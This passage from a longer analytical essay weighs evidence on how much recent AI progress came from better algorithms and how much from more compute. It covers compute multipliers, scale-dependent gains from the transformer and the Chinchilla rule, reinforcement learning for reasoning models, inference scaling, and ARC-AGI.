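The largest factor is data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat from a carefully selected collection of educational text. Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they cut that number 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, and the learning algorithm alone cuts it about 1.26-fold a year. These figures are guesses about one small model, and Byrnes did not check them in detail, but they show that a 600-fold fall in cost can include very little improvement in learning algorithms.

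### Compute multipliers and double counting

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025. He wrote that leading companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains, which he measures in dollars. These multipliers are often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. His team had estimated in 2020 that such improvements combined to give a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that by 2025 the factor was about 4.

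Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain each year hard to believe. Amodei had worked on transformer models for about seven years, and gains at that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over that time. Byrnes estimates that gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, are probably less than tenfold. He suspects that Amodei is counting some improvements twice.

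In the previous section, a company's engineers brought utilisation back from 40% to 60% after it bought more chips. If the purchase doubled its number of chips, its useful compute also doubled. But if an analyst records a twofold increase in compute and Amodei records a 1.5-fold multiplier for the programming, multiplying the two figures gives a threefold increase. In Byrnes's other example, engineers adapt training to a new chip that works with less precise numbers, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might call this an algorithmic gain, while an outsider would credit the new chip.

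Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has seen results that outsiders have not. They may also be measuring different things. Amodei's multipliers are savings in money, and good programming saves money. Amodei noted that the 2020 estimate had left out hardware and running efficiency, so his fourfold figure may include them. A dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, and removing that gain leaves about threefold. Amodei's figure may be good for planning a budget, but multiplying it by growth in compute that already includes the same savings exaggerates progress.

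### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The writer forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

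Lines like these are often based on a handful of models. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year, which is implausible. The comparison mostly shows that Grok 4 used more compute than that level of performance required.

Mertens and colleagues also found much faster progress among small models than at the frontier. The compute that major developers needed for a corrected score of at least 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and almost 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller model to imitate the original.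 The compute figure seems to cover only this training, not the training of the original.

Catching up is therefore weak evidence of how much further a new method would take the largest training run. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is possible. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern techniques let extremely small models match much larger ones. The relevant evidence for the acceleration view is progress at the frontier, and compute accounts for more of that progress up to early 2025 than the catch-up rates suggest.

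Since then, the frontier has advanced with less growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, mainly because OpenAI put more effort into post-training. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. If efficiency improved only 2.83-fold a year, compute accounted for at most about 30% of those models' progress. When Mertens and colleagues added back ten reasoning models they had excluded, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

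These figures count only the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, much of it on experiments, and expected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who holds the scaling-only view can argue that larger budgets also produced the better methods. The standard accounts cannot test that argument, because they treat improvement in methods as a function of time rather than of spending.

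Most of these accounts also assume that a method's gain is the same at every compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that the gains depend heavily on the budget, so some of the progress the accounts attribute to new methods may come from using older ones at a larger scale.

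## How a few old ideas can look like steady invention

When a method saves a larger share of compute as budgets grow, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the last new idea. If every better method saved the same share of compute at any budget, rising efficiency would mean that researchers kept finding new methods.

### A gain that grows with the budget

A model's reducible loss is the part of its loss above the minimum in its scaling law. Suppose that with training compute C, an old method gives a reducible loss of aC^(−α) and a new one gives bC^(−β). The exponents α and β determine how steeply the loss falls as compute grows, and a and b determine how high each curve starts.

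A developer who wants to match the old method's result with the new method needs a different amount of compute, C′, where

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, so the new method is a scale-dependent improvement. For example, if α is 0.075 and β is 0.1, the power is 0.25, and a 10,000-fold rise in compute makes the gain ten times larger without any new idea.

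C in this formula is the compute the old method uses. Developers who have switched set their budgets for the new method, and the gain is proportional to that budget raised to the power β/α − 1, which is one third here. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, uses an estimate that frontier compute budgets grow 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the gain in the example would rise by about 61% a year, and an analyst who assumed that each new method saves a fixed share of compute would report 61% annual progress in algorithms. If budgets began to grow tenfold a year, the same analyst would report 115% and might conclude that research had accelerated.

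Measures of capability can have the same problem. In its main estimate of algorithmic progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains do not depend on the budget, and it leaves the possibility that they do to future work.

### Experiments on very small models

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. One of the largest differences came from normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The model needed 1.87 times as much compute when normalisation came after each block of calculation instead of before it. It needed 1.67 times as much with an older, simpler optimiser than AdamW, 1.44 times as much with an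 older way of marking each token's position in the text, and only 1.17 times as much with an older activation function.

Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. When the team reversed four of the post-2017 changes at once, the older transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, not the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results. Similarly, the full move from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a predicted 21.7. An old part looks worse when tested among new ones, which exaggerates the gain from replacing it. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

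The team estimates from other researchers' results that the innovations it did not test contribute less than another tenfold gain. That puts the total gain at small budgets below 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. This is far below the 22,000-fold estimate in the previous section.

The team then looked for the missing progress at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, C^(−0.089) for a 2017-style transformer and C^(−0.093) for the modern one. With the exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the formula above gives a gain that grows about 1.9-fold for every tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute. The team estimates that the gap between these two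 designs is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 26-fold at a loss of 4.4.

The two transformer curves were nearly parallel, as were the curves for AdamW and the older optimiser. In these experiments, the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers depended strongly on scale, while the later changes the team tested reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

### What the Chinchilla rule was worth

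The other scale-dependent improvement in the paper is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data. The team calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by assuming that DeepMind's scaling law was correct and working out the loss a developer would get by following the earlier advice.

At 10²² FLOP, for example, their formulas for the earlier advice give a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. DeepMind's law gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The next table shows the gain from switching, calculated from the formula in the paper's appendix.

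| Training compute under the earlier advice (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

The two rules recommend almost the same model at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching gains nothing there. Beyond that, the earlier rule's recommendations get worse as budgets grow. Someone who discovered the Chinchilla rule when budgets were near 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had trouble showing that it mattered.

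### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extended them to a typical large training budget for 2023, based on the compute trend among notable models. The latest version of their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2026), gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. Earlier versions gave other totals, including 6,930-fold for 2023.

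| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6 | 12% |

By this estimate, two changes made five years apart account for 88% of the progress. Total progress is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.83-fold in the older estimate. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is about 6.5-fold. Better data and many small innovations may explain the gap, or the older figure may be too high.

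*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the apparently steady flow of improvements came partly from using an old method as the baseline. The transformer's lead over that baseline grew with compute, and analysts mistook the growing lead for a series of further inventions.

### Progress compared with what?

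The measured growth rate can depend on which model is used as the standard. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, close to the 61% in the invented example and for the same reason. The same models have a constant twofold gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, so the growth rate is zero. If the standard is a transformer trained on the pre-Chinchilla advice, the rate varies with the budget.

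All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with an LSTM shows how much the field would lose if it had to give up the transformer. It doesn't show whether researchers have found anything new since, and the saving is hypothetical, because no company would now train an LSTM on a frontier budget. To find out whether methods are still improving, an analyst needs to compare this year's method with last year's at the same budget. Published trends rarely include this comparison, because companies keep most of their recent methods secret.

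Measured progress over a fixed old method can keep rising even when developers gain nothing over the methods they already have. This is a more serious problem for the acceleration view than the usual warning that past trends may not continue, because the new ideas that seem to drive the trend may never have existed.

### A second attempt to sort the methods

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already divided improvements in a similar way. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large budgets, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large ones. They estimated gains from published results, then tested some of the methods on small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

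| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
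| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each position use only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several attention calculations. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip, which cut training time by a fifth to a third in these tests.

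The pattern fits the idea that the biggest advances need scale. Sparse and multi-query attention did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. But the paper reports no benefit from either, and two sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The results also seem to contain an error. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified network, 3.418 against 3.542, so its gain should be at least 1 under the paper's definition, but the paper gives 0.964. Correcting this would strengthen the case that sparse attention improves with scale.

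The compute-independent methods did not quite fit their name either, since their combined gain was 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. If that decline is real and continues, these methods would contribute even less at the frontier. But each model trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, well short of convergence, so the decline could also come from comparing models at different stages of training.

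The estimate of 20 to 50 for the transformer is also imprecise. It comes from machine translation results in the original 2017 paper, and the higher figure compares a transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. An ensemble needs a lot of compute to reach a given score. The estimate is still reasonable evidence that the gain was already large at the compute budgets of 2017.

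Henry Josephson, one of the team, later put the claim more strongly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), attributing perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. That share depends on published estimates that are hard to compare, so the number means little. The underlying ranking, which puts the transformer far ahead of everything else, agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar ranking but draws heavily on those experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

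### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, took about four million times as much. A straight line on a logarithmic chart may continue that far, but nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute to check.

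The advice that the Chinchilla rule replaced also came from fitted scaling laws, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* relies on even smaller experiments, so its findings may be wrong for the same reason.

The result is also sensitive to the exponents, which differ by 0.026 between the LSTM and the modern transformer. When the team made this difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The curves fit the data closely, but that can't rule out a bias in how the team trained one of the designs. Across the whole range, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

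The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but the team found very little work on how to scale LSTMs. To make the comparison fairer, they tuned the learning rate separately for each design and turned off dropout, which lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. However, a developer with a million times the budget might have chosen a deeper network and found a way to train it. Training also carried errors back through only 32 tokens at a time in each 128-token stretch of text, which may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn longer connections. The team acknowledges that better tuning could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

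The short texts in the experiments may bias the comparison in the other direction, by missing some of what the transformer contributes in modern systems. The transformer is good at using information from far back in a text, but 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, and modern systems work with much longer documents.

The team ran no experiments on data. They cite a study that claims a tenfold gain for one carefully selected dataset, but in that study most common web datasets are within a factor of three of each other. Some gains from data may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a finding that filtering out poor text helps at small budgets but hurts at large enough ones. If that holds generally, a lab that tests its filters on small models will overestimate how much they help frontier models.

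The analysis also excludes post-training, which has supplied much of the recent improvement. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for doing so. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and Forethought says the evidence is not conclusive.

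The most specific challenge is to how Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts. They assume a fixed gain of at most twofold, taken from earlier studies, because the method is hard to test in tiny models. Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The larger gain is at the smaller budget, so unless the two designs differ a great deal, at least one figure must be far from correct. Both studies still suggest that the gain is more than twofold and grows with compute.

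If so, scale-dependent improvements would account for even more of the total than the team's 88%. But the list of important ideas would also get longer, and the finding of zero progress against a dense transformer would no longer hold, because newer models would pull further ahead of it each year. The general point about standards of comparison would still hold, since that growing lead could come from using one old idea at larger budgets.

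### Why the best ideas suited large budgets

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses two possible explanations for these results in an appendix. Good methods may naturally work best at large scale, or researchers may have found this kind of method because they needed it.

The paper begins with the conventional formula, C = A × T, where C now stands for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. As an extreme alternative, it proposes C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

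If this second formula is true and A stays at 100, raising compute from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 raises capability from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, and reports that algorithms doubled in quality at every step, even though they never changed. The formula is deliberately extreme, but it shows how good methods that already exist can look like a series of new discoveries when they need more compute to show their full benefit.

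Gundlach's experiments show that gains from the transformer vary with the budget, at least over the range the team tested, which is enough to make the conventional formula unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues say the results show "conclusively" that the formula is wrong, but that is too strong for extrapolations from such small models.

The paper then suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. A laboratory that expects ten times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale, and it will be able to test them. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers might have tried to get more from small training runs, as some academic groups do now.

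On this explanation, progress at small scale was slow partly because researchers were looking elsewhere. The online contest to train a small language model quickly gives this some support, since people who tried hard to improve small runs found many ways to do it. But the contest measured time, so some of the speedup came from using the chips better, and many of the ideas may have come from laboratories with large budgets.

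Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A badly built transformer might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of the 1,000 times possible with a good one, but the advantage would still be obvious. At 2012 budgets, the same mistakes could have hidden the benefit entirely.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubts that researchers need such large runs. He argues that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of modern chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Both could be right if experiments of that size are large enough to show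 which gains grow with scale. Companies would then need growing budgets to find these gains, but would not have to test every idea in a full frontier run.

### Dividing the credit

When an idea helps more at larger scales, the credit for progress can't all be divided cleanly between ideas and compute. Suppose a transformer trained with 1 unit of compute matches an LSTM trained with 10, and a transformer trained with 10,000 units matches an LSTM trained with 1,000,000. A company that moves from a 1-unit LSTM to a 10,000-unit transformer increases its effective compute a million-fold.

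If the company switches design first, the new design contributes a factor of 10 and the larger budget contributes 100,000. If it raises the budget first, the budget contributes 10,000 and the design contributes 100. Whichever change comes second is credited with an extra factor of 10. Shapley values would split that factor equally, but this is a bookkeeping rule and can't be used to determine which change was responsible, because the extra factor exists only when a company makes both.

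These results support the scaling-only view better than a simple comparison of budgets does. They suggest that two changes, from 2017 and 2022, produced most of the measured progress in pre-training up to 2023, and that much of the later growth came from applying them with more compute. Most other changes to the transformer brought only small gains, which also fits the complaint that day-to-day research has mostly produced variations on one design.

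The same results are evidence against any version of that view in which ideas hardly matter. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a company that had kept the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute by 2023, which no budget could have covered, so the money was worth spending largely because the transformer existed.

People who think research is accelerating can fairly argue that it produces rare, large advances whose value becomes clear only later, and that a quiet period may only mean that nobody has yet run the right idea at the right scale. But a smooth efficiency curve isn't evidence that such advances are becoming more frequent. Two large advances in eleven years are too few to show whether the rate is rising or falling, and these experiments only cover the period up to 2023, a year before companies began to release reasoning models.

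## Whether reasoning models and new architectures are a break

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, the same year that capability growth sped up. Reasoning models are the best candidate for a fundamental advance since the Chinchilla rule.

### How reasoning training works

To train a reasoning model, developers start with a pre-trained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025) typically used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per training step, and allowed about 12,000 tokens of reasoning for each attempt.

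A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The cycle then repeats with new attempts.

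Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nobody has to write a worked solution, because the reward depends only on the final answer. If checking a sum halfway through leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often. But if all 16 attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Writing out more steps helps because a transformer does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it gets another pass through its layers and can look the result up later. To add a hundred numbers, for example, it can keep a running total. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave sums like this to five models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As the lists got longer,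 correct answers also got longer, and the chance of getting one fell roughly exponentially.

One reason for such a fall is that small errors multiply. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets them all right about once in 38,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier" and argues that reinforcement learning overcomes it by making existing skills more reliable.

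### A tenfold gain, and what it costs to use

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain. They fitted a curve showing how the scores of OpenAI's models rose with pre-training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of doctoral-level science questions. Their estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about ten.

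The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute, so a larger training budget can't explain a gain of this size. Ho and Berg think the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on scale, because Gundlach's team estimated a far larger gain from the transformer at 2023 budgets.

The estimate is rough because it rests on few models and, for Anthropic, assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Reasoning training brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph. Most benchmarks have clear right answers, so reasoning training probably helps less with ordinary work than benchmark results suggest.

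Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. Ho and Berg credited about half of the gain to training and half to these extra tokens. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain they credited to training also came from longer answers.

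Toby Ord corrected for answer length in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the length of the older model's answers. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
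|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long, which made each one about 30 times as expensive. This is good evidence for the scaling-only view, because most of the improvement appeared only with more computation. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of models, in the first generation of reasoning models.

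Ord also says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long reasoning productively. An older model that wrote 30 times as much would not necessarily do better. Some of the gain therefore requires both the training and the extra compute, just as the transformer's full benefit requires a large budget. Ord's percentages describe what happened when training came first, not what longer answers would have achieved alone.

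An untrained model can use extra compute more crudely, by trying repeatedly. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt, ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give it 63%. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, part of this curve looks like a steady climb. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's published results for o1 look similar, so OpenAI's chart alone can't show how much better o1 was than brute force.

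Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains come largely with longer answers, but argues that the cost of reaching a given score soon falls. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count, by about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, though this may be too high if small models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

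Longer answers may also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing the cost of the model's work with what a person would charge. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times as many tokens, the ratio of the two stays the same. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrates the argument with made-up data. The experiments by Laber and colleagues make it plausible that bigger problems need longer answers, but don't show which explanation fits the frontier models better.

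### Whether training adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems that their base models could not. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

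Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

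Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound solution. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the team checked only two problems. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems its base model could not.

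Later work also finds that RLVR often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but disputes the explanation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total hid the gains. This is fair evidence of improvement, though the base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems on rare attempts. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256.

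Chance can also explain the losses. If a model finds the right method in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts misses it 85% of the time, and training may reinforce other methods before the right one receives a reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves.

The most detailed comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), allowed models up to 1,024 attempts. It mostly found the same pattern as Yue's team, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

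They also used a language model to classify the methods in the answers. Training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used binary search, and the team's theory explains wider coverage without any new methods.

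Experiments that control what a model learns in pre-training avoid some of this doubt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced real gains on problems slightly harder than those in pre-training, but not on problems that were already familiar or much too hard. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a similar emerging consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

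The dispute continues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reported that training changed a model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports Yue's side, but the evidence covers only one kind of representation.

The multiplicative barrier means the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A model that goes from 90% to 98% reliability per step has learned no new kind of step, but it can now sometimes finish a 100-step problem that it would almost never have finished before. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition. A more important limitation is that most of these experiments used fairly small open models and short training runs, so their results may not apply to frontier models. Epoch says that more reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with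 any amount of inference compute, and gives many of METR's tasks as examples.

Even if training on rewards added no abilities, it could still be an important new method, because few users can afford 1,000 attempts at every question and someone has to recognise the right answer among them. But the basic technique of making rewarded actions more likely is old, and researchers had published it by 1992. By 2024, they had pre-trained models that succeeded at hard problems often enough to learn from the rewards. The break therefore depended on years of scaling, but getting the same scores by scaling pre-training further would have cost much more.

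### How far the new method scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to find out how results improve with more reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems a model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, R₀ is 25%, A is 61%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 43% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 10,000, 59% after 20,000 and 60% after 40,000, so the last doubling of compute adds less than two points.

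When the team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. This makes reinforcement learning look more like pre-training, where developers can forecast what a larger budget will achieve.

To get past the ceiling, a developer has to change something other than the length of the run. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and matched the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, as did some technical changes. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Most other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

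The team's best recipe combined only existing methods. That fits the complaint that research now consists of variations, yet the recipe beat the established ones at every large budget the team tried. The recipe also bears on another of Ord's arguments. From OpenAI's chart for o1, he calculated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the improvement that longer answers produced with 100 times more. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, that the chart has few data points, and that Khatri's recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Khatri's runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the reply shows that Ord's figure is uncertain but doesn't provide a better one.

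The early gains took little compute because developers had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A tenfold increase from there would raise total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase would more than triple it. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Part of the progress after o1 therefore came from applying more compute to the same idea, and developers can't keep increasing it at that rate for long.

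### ARC-AGI as a test of who was right

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills given what it already knows, which is how he defines intelligence. He thought scaling could not provide this. In his view, language models had memorised a vast number of patterns and could apply them to familiar problems, but could not put together a new solution when none of those patterns fitted. When he helped launch the ARC Prize in June 2024, its organisers said that progress towards general intelligence had stalled and that new ideas were needed.

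For several years the results supported his view. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of the test, and GPT-4o, released four years later and trained with much more compute, scored about 5%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. When it used 172 times as much compute to answer, it scored 87.5%.

Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute, and guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. He did not think o3 was generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He thought the result vindicated his claim that progress needed new ideas, though this one came from the programme he had criticised.

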